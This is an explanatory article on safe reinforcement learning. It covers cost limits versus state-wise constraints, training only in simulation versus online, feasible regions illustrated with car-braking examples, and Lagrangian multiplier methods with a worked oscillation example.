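# Safe reinforcement learning: safety only at the end of training versus safety throughout training

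## Safe reinforcement learning and its two training modes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score for what follows, and learns to favour the actions that score well. Safe reinforcement learning adds conditions that the program must meet while it tries to score well. For example, a car must not hit anything, and a drone must stay above a minimum height.

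A reinforcement learning system learns by trial and error, so it can do harm during training, before it is put into service. Some researchers let the system violate safety constraints during training and require only that the finished system satisfy them. Others require every real-world action to be safe from the start, which is possible only if the learner, or a mechanism that monitors it, begins with knowledge of its environment.

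### How the learning works

At each step the environment is in some *state*, for instance the position and speed of a car. The learner picks an *action*, the environment moves to a new state, and the learner receives a *reward*, which is a single number. The *policy* is the rule by which the learner chooses an action in each state. The *return* is the total reward over time, usually with a discount on rewards that come late. If the next state depends only on the present state and action, mathematicians call the arrangement a Markov decision process. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey from Carnegie Mellon University, write the goal as finding the policy $\pi$ with the largest expected return

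$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ at step $t$ and reaching state $s_{t+1}$, $\gamma$ is a discount factor below one, and $\tau$ is the trajectory, the sequence of states and actions that the policy produces.

A *value function* gives the expected return from a state if the learner follows its policy from there on. Many modern algorithms learn a value function alongside the policy, which is called actor-critic learning. The actor is the policy, and the critic is an estimate of the value function, often for a state and action together. After each batch of experience, the algorithm corrects the critic using the rewards received, then adjusts the actor towards actions to which the critic assigns high values. According to the documentation of SCOPE-RL, a software library,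 the critic makes updates steadier and uses data better than the plain policy-gradient method, which has no critic.

The actor also has to try actions it does not yet favour. In a video game example from National Taiwan University lecture slides, an actor that always moves left never learns what would have happened if it had fired. The algorithm therefore adds randomness to the actions. This loses a few points in a game, but in traffic it may make the car swerve into the next lane.

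The danger is usually greatest at the start of training, because a policy begins with random parameters. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) shows this in a simulated emergency-braking task. The policy's trajectory ended in a constraint violation after 50 training steps, but stayed entirely within the constraint after 10,000.

Algorithms also differ in whether they use a *model*, meaning anything that predicts the next state from the present state and action. A model-based learner uses a model, either supplied by engineers or fitted to data, to look ahead or to generate practice experience. A model-free learner adjusts its policy and critic directly from the transitions it has experienced. With a good model, a learner can rule out an unsafe action that nobody has tried, whereas a model-free learner on its own has to take the action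 to find out that it is unsafe. However, a bad model can lead a learner to accept an action that it should have ruled out.

### Cost limits and state-wise constraints

A designer can write a safety condition as a limit on a total. Each step then carries a safety cost $C(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ as well as a reward, and the policy has to keep the expected total cost at or below a chosen number $d$:

$$J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t C(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right] \le d.$$

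This is a *cost limit*. A Markov decision process with one or more cost limits is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). Most early work on safe reinforcement learning used CMDPs or a limit on the probability of failure.

A *state-wise constraint* requires $C(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) \le w$ for each transition on the trajectory, with no averaging over steps or episodes. Control engineers often write the same requirement as $h(x_t) \le 0$ for $t = 0, 1, 2, \dots$, where $x_t$ is the state and $h$ is positive for unacceptable states.

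Suppose a robot carries parcels across a workshop in episodes of 100 steps. The safety cost is 1 for each step in a marked zone under a press and 0 otherwise, and the cost limit is 2 per episode, without discounting. One policy takes a longer route around the zone in nine episodes out of ten, and in the tenth it cuts through and spends ten steps inside. Its expected cost per episode is $0.1 \times 10 = 1$, so it satisfies the CMDP constraint. But it violates the state-wise constraint $C \le 0$ in one episode out of ten, and a single step in the zone is enough for the press to destroy the robot.

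In theory, a designer can close the gap by setting $d = 0$, since costs that are never negative can have an expected total of zero only if they are zero with probability one. But Zhao and colleagues report that standard cost-limit methods fail to reach zero violations even with the limit set at zero. Krasowski (2024), in a thesis on motion planning for autonomous vehicles, similarly objects to methods that handle safety through the reward or constrained optimisation, arguing that they give safety "in expectation only" and guarantee nothing in states unlike those seen in training.

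The right form of constraint depends on the task. A limit on the total is sensible for wear on a gearbox, where no single step matters much. Zhao and colleagues consider tasks where each step must be safe. A car must avoid collisions at every moment, whatever its record so far, and a robot holding a glass may let go only over a stable surface, because one mistake ends the task.

State-wise constraints also require looking ahead, because a system can satisfy them now and still be unable to avoid violating them later. For example, a car two metres from a wall at full speed has not yet violated a constraint, but no action can prevent the crash. Methods that guarantee safety at every step must therefore keep the system inside its feasible region, the set of states from which some policy can satisfy the constraints forever.

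### Two training modes

*State Constraints and Safety Consideration* (Li, 2023), a chapter of a textbook on reinforcement learning and optimal control, proposed two basic training modes for finding a safe policy. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) cites the textbook for two modes that differ in where the learning happens.

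In offline training with online implementation (OTOI), the agent learns in a virtual environment and then acts in the real one. Yang and colleagues associate this mode with high-fidelity simulators and very large sets of recorded data. It does not need safe exploration, the requirement that every interaction during training satisfy the constraints, because a simulated crash harms no one. Learning from a fixed set of recorded data is also harmless because the agent does not act while it learns. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this approach promising if there is enough data or an accurate enough simulator. Errors in the simulator can cause harm once the policy controls a real car.

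In simultaneous online training and implementation (SOTI), the agent learns while it acts in the real environment, where a collision during training can injure someone. It may start from scratch or fine-tune a policy already learned by OTOI. Yang and colleagues argue that many applications in robotics and driving need this mode because the physics is complex, task-specific data are scarce, and perfect simulators are rarely available. They require every interaction to satisfy the state constraints, and stopping a run just before a violation does not count as avoiding it. A real aircraft, for example, cannot be reset in mid-air like a simulated one and has to be flown until it lands. Each intermediate policy must therefore be safe for as long as the task continues.

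Zhao and colleagues divide safe reinforcement learning by when the policies must be safe. Let $\pi_1, \pi_2, \dots, \pi_n$ be the policies that an algorithm passes through during training, and let $\bar{\Pi}_C$ be the set of policies that satisfy the state-wise constraint. Safety after convergence requires only the last policy, $\pi_n$, to be in $\bar{\Pi}_C$. Safety during training requires every $\pi_i$ with $i \le n$ to be in $\bar{\Pi}_C$. A guarantee about $\pi_n$ alone is a *final guarantee*.

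The divisions by place and by time mostly coincide, since an engineer with a good simulator can accept a guarantee that covers only the end of training, while one who trains on a public road needs safety throughout. But a laboratory may let a light robot arm learn by bumping into foam blocks and require safety only at the end. Researchers also often run safe-exploration algorithms in simulators to count violations before they trust the algorithms with hardware.

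Zhao and colleagues suggest that safety after convergence suits situations in which early actions are unlikely to cause harm and the risk grows as the agent becomes more proficient. This seems to conflict with the evidence that barely trained policies are the most likely to break constraints. The advice makes sense if early violations do little harm, as with the foam blocks, where the arm breaks its constraint constantly in the first hour but damages nothing. It doesn't justify waiting until convergence for safety when an early violation is as harmful as a late one.

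When safety is needed only at the end of training, the learner can visit unsafe states, which helps it find policies with a high return, and the designer needs few assumptions about the system. Requiring safety throughout training is more conservative and more demanding. Yang and colleagues explain that a learner that knows nothing about the environment can find out which transitions are unsafe only by making them, and they conclude that safe exploration is almost impossible without prior knowledge. In their framework, that knowledge is an uncertain model, which gives a set of possible next states for each state and action rather than a single one. *Mixed training* here means any training that combines a model or other prior knowledge with real data and keeps the real interactions safe.

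### Safety in training does not depend on a model-free or model-based learner

The two modes differ in when safety must hold, not in whether the learner uses a model. Li held that algorithms for both modes can be designed in model-free and model-based settings.

*From Learning to Safety* (2025), a paper on data-driven control, states that learning-based control, especially without an explicit model, cannot fully guarantee safety unless a safety filter regulates it. This filter, or *safeguard*, sits between the policy and the environment and replaces unsafe actions with safe ones. The learner can remain model-free. *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes such a safeguard and claims provable safety throughout training. In the version that Zhao and colleagues review, PPO, a widely used model-free algorithm, proposes an action. The safeguard tries the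 action for one step in a black-box simulator and, if the result is unsafe, looks for the closest safe action. In *Learn With Imagination*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) also put a safety monitor with black-box dynamics around a learner and report zero violations during training on high-dimensional robotics tasks.

The safeguard in the implicit safe set algorithm is also described as model-free, because it needs no equations of motion. It still needs something that can predict the result of one step, so the prior knowledge is now in the safeguard instead of the learner.

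Without a simulator, the safety guarantee has to be weaker. *A Safe Exploration Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* presents an algorithm that keeps expected cost within a limit during learning, without a model or a simulator. It uses a logarithmic barrier, a penalty that grows without bound as the expected cost nears the limit, so that each update stops short of the limit. Because the constraint applies to expected cost, every policy during training can satisfy it and still take some unsafe steps, as the parcel robot did. The result therefore does not contradict what Yang and colleagues say about strict constraints at every step.

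Some systems combine both kinds of learner. *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems* (2024) runs two agents in parallel. One uses an estimated model to predict and avoid unsafe states, and the other is model-free and learns from experience. A "focus module" blends their actions according to the state. At first it gives more weight to the model-based agent in every state, and it gradually learns where to rely on the model-free one.

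A method's stated aim does not reliably show whether it provides safety throughout training or only after convergence. Zhao and colleagues place Conservative Safety Critics under safety after convergence. Its designers meant it for safe exploration, but it screens actions with a critic that is still learning. Zhao and colleagues also place Recovery RL under safety during training, but note that violations are inevitable because nothing guarantees that its pretrained critic will detect an unsafe action. An engineer can instead rely on the guarantee that a method's designers proved, provided its assumptions hold.

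### Interactions, training stability and violations

The two modes can be compared on three quantities, the simplest of which is the number of interactions with the environment that a learner needs. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Gu, Yang and colleagues, lists the amount of training data required to find a safe policy among the field's main questions. *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning* (2024) reports that, on a simulated task called BallCircle, an online method used 1.5 million interactions, while a method that first learned from recorded data and then fine-tuned online used 120,000.

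That ratio of more than twelve to one should be interpreted carefully, because the online method reached higher performance and the other method's count leaves out the interactions that produced the recorded data it started from. Simulated and real interactions also are not equivalent, since a million steps may take an afternoon of computing in a simulator but wear out a physical robot. A fair comparison counts simulated, recorded and real interactions separately.

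*Training stability* is how steadily return and cost settle as training proceeds. It is separate from the stability of the controlled system, such as whether a pendulum stays upright. Fan Yang (2023), in a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, traces unstable training to the conflict between maximising reward and satisfying the constraints. For example, some methods use a Lagrange multiplier, a weight on safety cost that rises when the learner exceeds the limit and falls when it complies, so the learner's objective keeps changing in response to its behaviour. Safeguards can also make training unstable, because the learner proposes one action and sees the outcome of a different one. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, treat smooth optimisation as a requirement of safe online learning, alongside the constraints.

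Researchers should count constraint violations separately for training and for the finished policy, because a final guarantee covers only the finished policy. The choice of measure also matters. The parcel robot breaks its constraint in 1% of its steps and 10% of its episodes, but its average cost is half the permitted amount, so a reader who saw only the average cost would think the robot was safe.

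Violations also provide data, which ties this measure to the number of interactions. Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026) prove in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration* that the error bound on a learned estimate of which states are safe grows as the share of violating samples shrinks. As a policy improves, it produces fewer of the violations its safety estimate needs, and it may become less safe as a result. The researchers therefore train an additional policy that seeks out violations while staying close to the original one, and learn from the samples of both. This takes some computing time in a simulator, but on a real road it would mean causing accidents on purpose, so an agent there has to learn about danger from another source.

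## The feasible region

An agent that must not cause accidents has to recognise danger before it violates a constraint. Hao, Liu and Xu (2026) therefore distinguish two sets in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*. The safe set contains every state that satisfies the constraints. The feasible set of a policy contains the states from which that policy keeps the system in the safe set at every later step.

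The feasible region widens the second idea from one policy to all policies. If each state and action lead to exactly one next state, and the constraint is again $h(x) \le 0$, the region is

$$X^* = \{x_0 : \text{some policy gives } h(x_t) \le 0 \text{ for } t = 0, 1, 2, \dots\}.$$

This definition covers infinitely many future steps, and nobody can check them one by one. Control invariance reduces the problem to a single step. A set is *control invariant* if every state in it has an action that keeps the system in the set. If every state in the set also satisfies the constraint, a controller can keep the system safe forever by choosing such an action at each step, so every state in the set is feasible. The region $X^*$ is control invariant because a policy that keeps the system safe forever from one state also does so from the next, so the next state is in $X^*$ too.

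### The stopping distance

Consider a car at speed $v$ and distance $d$ from a stationary obstacle, with maximum braking $a$. Under full braking it stops after $v/a$ seconds, and its average speed on the way is $v/2$, so it covers $v^2/(2a)$. The feasible region is therefore every combination of speed and distance with

$$d \ge \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

At 20 m/s with braking of 8 m/s², the car needs 25 m to stop. At 24 m from the obstacle, it has not crashed but can no longer avoid crashing. Even if the driver brakes as hard as possible, the car hits the obstacle two seconds later at 4 m/s. A monitor that measured only the distance would register the constraint as satisfied throughout those two seconds.

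The car cannot recover because no action increases the margin $m = d - v^2/(2a)$. If the driver brakes at rate $b$, the margin changes at the rate $-v(1 - b/a)$, so full braking keeps it constant and weaker braking reduces it. On the boundary, the only safe action is to brake fully. Further inside the region, the driver can still coast for a while, and a learner can use that freedom to earn reward.

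Now suppose the engineer knows only that the maximum braking lies between 6 and 8 m/s², perhaps because the road may be wet. A guarantee has to hold for the weakest braking, so the car needs at least $20^2/(2 \times 6) = 33.3$ m to stop. A car 30 m from the obstacle could stop in time if the true figure is 8, but that state must still be excluded because the car would hit the obstacle at more than 6 m/s if the figure is 6. Yang and colleagues handle this kind of uncertainty with feasible zones, which contain state-action pairs instead of states alone.

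In *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022) object to methods that rely on conservative prior estimates of the feasible set, because these estimates harm the learned policy's performance. Barring the strip between 25 m and 33.3 m can have the same effect, but better knowledge of the brakes narrows the strip. If the engineer could raise the lower limit from 6 to 7 m/s², the required distance would fall from 33.3 m to 28.6 m.

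### One policy's region and the maximum region

An agent that starts in the feasible region stays safe only if its policy takes actions that avoid a violation. Suppose a car's policy always brakes at 4 m/s², half of what the car can do. At 20 m/s, the car needs 50 m to stop. If an obstacle is 30 m away, the car hits it, although full braking would have stopped the car with 5 m to spare.

A crash can therefore mean that the situation was already hopeless or that the policy was poor. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) separated these cases by defining infeasible states as those unsafe under every policy, then defining a smaller feasible region for each policy. It judged safety by expected cost, whereas Yang and colleagues, in the January 2026 revision of their feasibility tutorial, use strict constraints at every step. They prove that any policy's feasible region lies inside the maximum region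 $X^*$, and that a policy applied inside its own region never violates the constraint.

A small region can also lower a policy's return, because it may leave out states on the best trajectory. A car that must keep 50 m from everything ahead at 20 m/s loses time in traffic where 30 m would be enough. Designers therefore want the policy's region to grow until it matches the maximum region.

### Initial and endless feasibility

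Planning and learning algorithms usually cannot impose the constraint on infinitely many future steps, so they use a substitute that covers a limited number of predicted steps. The tutorial calls this substitute the virtual-time constraint, to distinguish it from the real-time constraint, which the real system must meet. The designer can choose any virtual-time constraint that is at least as strict as the real-time constraint at the current step.

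A state is *initially feasible* if some policy can satisfy the substitute constraint from there. It is *endlessly feasible* if it is initially feasible and every state reached from it is too, whichever permitted policy the controller follows.

The gap between the initially feasible and endlessly feasible regions is large when the algorithm does not look far ahead. At 20 m/s with braking of 8 m/s², the car needs 25 m to stop. If a substitute constraint forbids only a collision within the next second, the car is initially feasible at 18 m, because it travels 16 m in one second of full braking. Even at 100 m it is not endlessly feasible, because the constraint lets it coast until it is 20 m away, which is too close to stop.

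The definition covers every permitted policy because the designer influences which one is selected only through the reward, and a reward for gentle braking may favour coasting. A particular policy can still be endlessly feasible from 100 m if it brakes early enough, so the tutorial defines initial and endless feasibility for policies as well as for states.

Yang and colleagues prove that as the look-ahead gets longer, fewer states pass the initial test and more are endlessly feasible. With an infinite look-ahead, both regions equal the maximum region. They illustrate this with a simulated car that can brake at up to 10 m/s² and chooses an action every 0.1 seconds. The reward is minus the square of the braking, and the constraint is that the distance to the obstacle never falls below zero.

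The test used model predictive control, which plans several steps ahead with a model, carries out the first action and then plans again. With a short look-ahead, the controller braked too late and crashed from some states inside the maximum region. With a look-ahead of ten steps, both the initially feasible region and the region where the controller stayed safe nearly matched the maximum region. Ten steps is one second, which is long enough for this car to stop from 10 m/s.

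A designer can also avoid the long look-ahead by using a constraint that already accounts for future states. A *feasibility function* $F$ assigns each state a number that is zero or less exactly when the state lies in the chosen region. For the car, $F = v^2/(2a) - d$ gives the maximum region. In the first example, $F$ equals 1 at a distance of 24 m because the car needs one metre more to stop. If the algorithm requires $F \le 0$ at the current state and the next one, initial and endless feasibility are the same.

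The function can also be too strict. The tutorial tested the control barrier function $B = kv^2 - d$. A control barrier function is a type of feasibility function that also limits how the system may approach the boundary. With $k = 0.05$, it matches the true stopping distance for brakes of 10 m/s². With $k = 0.5$, it requires ten times that distance, or 50 m instead of 5 m at 10 m/s, and the simulated car began to brake immediately. Even with $k = 0.05$, the car drove more cautiously than when only $F \le 0$ was required, because the barrier constraint let the margin shrink by no more than a tenth per step.

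### Acting on an unfinished policy

Yang and colleagues also trained reinforcement learning policies on the braking task. The maximum region stays the same throughout training because it depends only on the car and the obstacle, but the policy's region changes with every update.

The policy that crashed after 50 training steps started from a state where it satisfied the substitute constraint, which here used the stopping-distance function. One time step later, it could no longer satisfy that constraint. The car had not yet reached the obstacle, but a collision was already inevitable. The starting state was therefore initially feasible for this policy but outside its endlessly feasible region. After 10,000 training steps, the policy's endlessly feasible region had grown close to the maximum.

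Another set of plots, starting at iteration 10, shows where the early failures occur. The policy's region is small at that point, and fast cars leave the maximum region and crash. Under the stopping-distance constraint, the initially feasible region early in training is much larger than the endlessly feasible one, so passing the test for the next step is weak evidence that a barely trained policy is safe. All this evidence is visual because the tutorial plots the regions without measuring their areas.

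In principle, an engineer can use an unfinished policy on a real system if the system starts inside that policy's region, but this is difficult in practice. Yang and colleagues mapped the regions by running an episode from every state they plotted, and some of those episodes ended in crashes, which are harmless only in simulation. The region also assumes that the system follows the policy's own actions, so the random variation that a learner adds to explore can push the system out of it. On the boundary, anything less than full braking does this.

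Each update produces a new policy with its own region, and the safety of the old policy does not automatically carry over. If the guarantee covers only the final policy, the learner can ignore this problem until training ends. Safe exploration needs a region established before the agent acts, and a way to keep the agent inside it while the policy changes.

### Actor, critic and scenery

The region and the policy depend on each other, so Li proposed actor-critic-scenery, an architecture that learns them together. It adds a scenery, which is a feasibility function for the current policy, to the actor and critic of ordinary reinforcement learning. Each round of training consists of policy evaluation, region identification and policy improvement.

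Policy evaluation is the critic's usual task of estimating the return. Region identification estimates the states from which the current policy stays safe. One method, which comes from a branch of control theory called Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, uses the worst constraint value on the policy's future trajectory:

$$F^\pi(x) = \max_t h(x_t) = \max\{h(x),\, F^\pi(x')\},$$

where $x'$ is the state that follows $x$ under policy $\pi$. The second form relates each state to the next one only, so an algorithm can learn $F^\pi$ from observed transitions in the same way as it learns a critic, without a model. In practice researchers add a discount factor so that repeated updates converge, and the result approaches the true function as the factor approaches one.

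The algorithm then performs policy improvement. For states inside the region, it changes the policy to increase the return, but only with actions that keep the next state in the region. For states outside the region, it ignores the return and changes the policy to reduce $F^\pi$.

If a policy always brakes at 4 m/s², a car travelling at 20 m/s and 30 m from the obstacle is outside the policy's feasible region, with $F^\pi = 20$, because it would need 20 m more to stop. The update therefore makes the policy brake harder in this state, and once it brakes at 8 m/s² the state joins the region. At 80 m the policy is already safe, so the update can make it brake more gently, as long as the car stays within the old policy's region. *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) turned this scheme into an algorithm whose region, in theory, never shrinks.

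Learning the policy first and the region afterwards can fail badly. If the reward only penalises braking, the policy with the highest return never brakes, and its region contains no states in which the car is moving. An engineer who identified that region would learn only that the policy was useless. Learning the region first is also difficult, because a policy's region does not exist until there is a policy.

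When the engineer can work out the maximum region in advance, as with the stopping distance, the algorithm can instead hold the region fixed and learn only the policy. Li's argument for learning both together is strongest when nobody knows the dynamics well enough to work out the region. In the tutorial's second experiment, for instance, a simulated unicycle had to steer around a circular obstacle, and the researchers could not derive the reachability function by hand. They trained a neural network to approximate it alongside the policy. The resulting region was much larger than the one from a hand-designed barrier function, which excluded some starting states from which the unicycle avoided the obstacle.

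*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) warns that training a policy jointly with value functions for reward and feasibility can cause instability. An error in the estimated feasible region changes the policy, which in turn changes the region to be estimated. The tutorial describes an alternative for learning from recorded data that identifies the maximum feasible region separately from reward maximisation and policy learning.

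The region is also known only approximately. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, describes finding the largest feasible set as the main challenge for methods that optimise a policy within it. The computation needed to find the set exactly on a grid grows exponentially with the number of state dimensions. Neural networks scale better but often lack formal guarantees.

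Results on small problems are encouraging. In the braking test by Hao and colleagues, the learned boundary followed the reference boundary over most of the state space. The final policy was safe from every state they evaluated, and its return averaged about 1% below the optimum. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a unicycle test in which the learned set covered 98.18% of the grid points in a numerically computed maximum region.

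A coverage figure of this kind counts only the safe states that the learned set leaves out, and those errors only reduce return somewhat. The set may also wrongly include states from which the system may be unable to avoid a violation. On a real road, the learner must not discover such a mistake by crashing, so the estimate has to err on the side of leaving states out.

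## Safety only at the end of training

Methods that guarantee safety only at the end of training let the policy break its constraints during training, but they measure the safety cost and gradually push the policy towards safety. Most do this with a Lagrange multiplier, an adjustable weight on the safety cost.

### The Lagrangian and its updates

The task is to maximise the return $J(\pi)$ while keeping the expected safety cost $J_C(\pi)$ at or below the cost limit $d$. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, combine the two requirements in one score, the Lagrangian:

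$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_C(\pi) - d), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

A policy that exceeds the limit by 3 loses $3\lambda$ from its score. The designer wants the policy with the highest score when $\lambda$ takes its least favourable value. If a policy exceeds the limit, its score falls without bound as $\lambda$ grows. If it stays within the limit, its score is lowest at $\lambda = 0$, where it equals the return. The policy with the best worst-case score therefore solves the constrained problem.

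The algorithm searches for this policy by alternating two updates:

1. Run the current policy and estimate its return and safety cost from the data.
2. Hold $\lambda$ fixed and improve the policy, using reward minus $\lambda$ times cost as the reward.
3. Hold the policy fixed and replace $\lambda$ with $\max\{0,\ \lambda + \alpha(J_C(\pi) - d)\}$, where $\alpha$ is a step size.
4. Return to the first step.

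In optimisation theory, the policy is the primal variable and the multiplier is the dual variable, so researchers call this primal-dual training. Any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can update the policy, because for a fixed $\lambda$ the combined score is just another reward. Adding the multiplier to PPO gives PPO-Lagrangian, and adding it to TRPO, an older algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy, gives TRPO-Lagrangian. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the change takes relatively little code. Safe RLHF, a method for training language models, also uses such a multiplier.

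### A fast action and a slow one

Suppose a robot can do a job in two ways. The fast action has reward 10 and cost 4, and the slow action has reward 4 and cost 0. The cost limit is 1, and the multiplier $\lambda$ starts at 0 with a step size of 0.1. At each update, the learner picks the action with the higher value of reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, and picks the fast action if they tie.

The fast action scores $10 - 4\lambda$ and the slow one scores 4, so the agent chooses the fast action as long as $\lambda$ is at most 1.5. Each update under the fast action raises the multiplier $\lambda$ by $0.1 \times (4 - 1) = 0.3$, and each update under the slow action lowers it by 0.1.

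| Update | Multiplier before | Action | Cost | Multiplier after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | fast | 4 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | fast | 4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 | fast | 4 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.9 | fast | 4 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.2 | fast | 4 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 1.5 | fast (tie) | 4 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 1.8 | slow | 0 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 1.7 | slow | 0 | 1.6 |
| 9 | 1.6 | slow | 0 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.5 | fast (tie) | 4 | 1.8 |

The first six updates break the limit. Then three slow updates and one fast update repeat forever, with an average cost of 1 and an average reward of 5.5.

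A policy within the limit can earn at most 5.5. Choosing the fast action at random a quarter of the time would earn this, at an expected cost of 1. But the learner never reaches this policy. At every update, its policy is either always fast, which breaks the limit, or always slow, which earns only 4. The engineer gets whichever of the two the learner has when training stops.

A smaller step size doesn't solve the problem. With a step size of 0.01, the first 51 updates break the limit. After that, one update in four is still fast. The multiplier stays closer to 1.5, but the policy switches completely each time the multiplier crosses that value.

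Computing the best multiplier exactly is even worse. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, show that for a fixed policy the best multiplier is zero if the cost is under the limit and the largest permitted value if it is over. If the largest permitted value is above 1.5, the learner in the example would alternate between fast and slow, and its average cost would be 2, twice the limit.

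### Average-iterate and last-iterate guarantees

The multiplier adds up the past violations, which is why the average cost approaches the limit. After $T$ updates, the average excess over the limit is at most

$$\frac{\lambda_T - \lambda_0}{\alpha T}.$$

In the example, the multiplier is 1.6 after 100 updates, so the average cost is $1 + 1.6/(0.1 \times 100) = 1.16$. After 1,000 updates, the average cost is 1.016. As long as the multiplier stays bounded, the excess over 1 shrinks towards zero, even if the policy changes sharply from one update to the next.

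This is an *average-iterate* guarantee, which covers the average of all the policies but no individual policy. To use it, an engineer has to store every policy and draw one at random for deployment. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, object that this takes a lot of memory and that the constraint holds only on average over the draw. If the engineer drew a policy for each robot from the repeating cycle in the example, one robot in four would always take the fast action, at four times the permitted cost.

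A *last-iterate* guarantee covers the policy that training ends with. To get one, researchers usually add a small bonus for randomness in the policy, called entropy regularisation. The learner then changes its probabilities gradually instead of switching from one action to the other. In the example, if the bonus has weight 1 and the learner finds the best policy at each update, it chooses the fast action with probability

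$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(6 - 4\lambda)}}.$$

This probability falls smoothly from almost 1 towards a quarter, its value under the best policy. The expected cost is 3.99 at the first update, about 1.23 at the tenth, and within 0.01 of the limit at the twentieth. A last-iterate guarantee improves the final policy, but the cost approaches the limit from above, so every policy during training still exceeds the limit and training is not safe.

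Lu and colleagues found that a standard primal-dual method oscillated on a problem with two actions, while their own entropy-regularised method converged to the best return with no constraint violation. They also prove a last-iterate guarantee for a method that updates the policy once per multiplier update. The number of policy-gradient evaluations this method needs to come within an error $\epsilon$ of the best return and of the limit grows roughly as $1/\epsilon^{3.5}$, so halving the error takes about eleven times as many. If the learner instead solves for the policy accurately before each multiplier update, the number grows as $1/\epsilon^2$, but each multiplier update takes more work.

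Guarantees of this kind are fairly recent. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) claimed the first one with a convergence rate for methods that update the policy and multiplier together at comparable speeds. Many proofs assume that training has a positive probability of starting in any given state. A simulator can start a car at full speed one metre from a wall, but doing this with a real car would be dangerous. Lu and colleagues remove this assumption.

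### What the proofs leave out

All these results concern the expected total cost, so a policy that meets the limit exactly can still cause serious harm in some episodes, as the parcel robot did. The strongest results apply only to small problems in which the algorithm stores a separate probability for each action in each state, or to policies with a simple formula. Neural networks fit neither case, because changing the policy in one state also changes it in others.

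The proof by Yu and colleagues covers stored probabilities with an entropy bonus and allows for errors in the estimated values. The policy and multiplier converge if these errors shrink to zero. Otherwise, the theorem guarantees only that the policy ends up near the point of convergence, at a distance that depends on the errors. That point is the best constrained policy only if one setting has exactly the right value, and calculating this value requires knowing the best multiplier in advance.

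Finite data cause a further problem when violations are rare. Suppose a policy violates its constraint in 1% of episodes and the algorithm collects 20 episodes per update. The chance that a batch contains no violation is $0.99^{20}$, or about 82%. In most updates the policy would look safe, and then a single violation could make the estimated cost jump.

Yu, Xu and Zhang (2022) acknowledge in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Safety Editor Policy* that a learner without prior knowledge of what is unsafe can meet its safety limit only asymptotically, as training continues indefinitely.

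### Damping the oscillation

Zhang and colleagues explain the oscillation by comparing the multiplier to an integral controller, which responds to accumulated error. Such a controller reacts late because its response has to build up before it has any effect, and then has to fall again. In the example, the fast action still scores higher for six updates while the multiplier builds up. Once the multiplier has passed 1.5, it takes three updates with the slow action to come back down.

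PID Lagrangian methods set the multiplier using the accumulated violation, the present excess over the limit, and the trend in that excess. The last two terms let the multiplier rise before a long run of violations has built up. But the strength of all three terms has to be tuned, and settings that work on one task often fail on another.

Zhang and colleagues propose an alternative that estimates disturbances in the cost and compensates for them. It also replaces the fixed limit $d$ with a target that starts at the policy's current cost and gradually falls to $d$. This deliberately lets the policy exceed $d$ early in training. They report up to 74% fewer violations and up to 67% lower average cost on standard tasks.

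Yu, Song and colleagues instead recompute the multiplier after each batch from two averages of the cost. One is the ordinary mean, and the other gives more weight to episodes whose return is still high after subtracting the penalty. If the most rewarding episodes also have high costs, the multiplier can rise before the mean cost reaches the limit. A quadratic penalty on the multiplier makes it change smoothly.

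HASARD is a benchmark in which the agent sees through a first-person camera. On this benchmark, the method combined with PPO earned a higher mean reward than the human baseline in six of 18 settings while staying within the mean cost budget.

According to the textbook, the policy violates its constraints if the multiplier reacts too slowly. But Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks*, found that speeding up the multiplier can sharply reduce performance. They recommend giving it a much lower learning rate than the policy.

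The problem was especially severe in Feasible Actor-Critic, which uses a neural network to give each state its own multiplier. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this partly to the way networks generalise, since a large multiplier learned at a hazard can spread to safe states nearby. It proposes adding a quadratic penalty, which responds to a violation immediately, before the multiplier has fully adjusted.

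### When safety removes the evidence of danger

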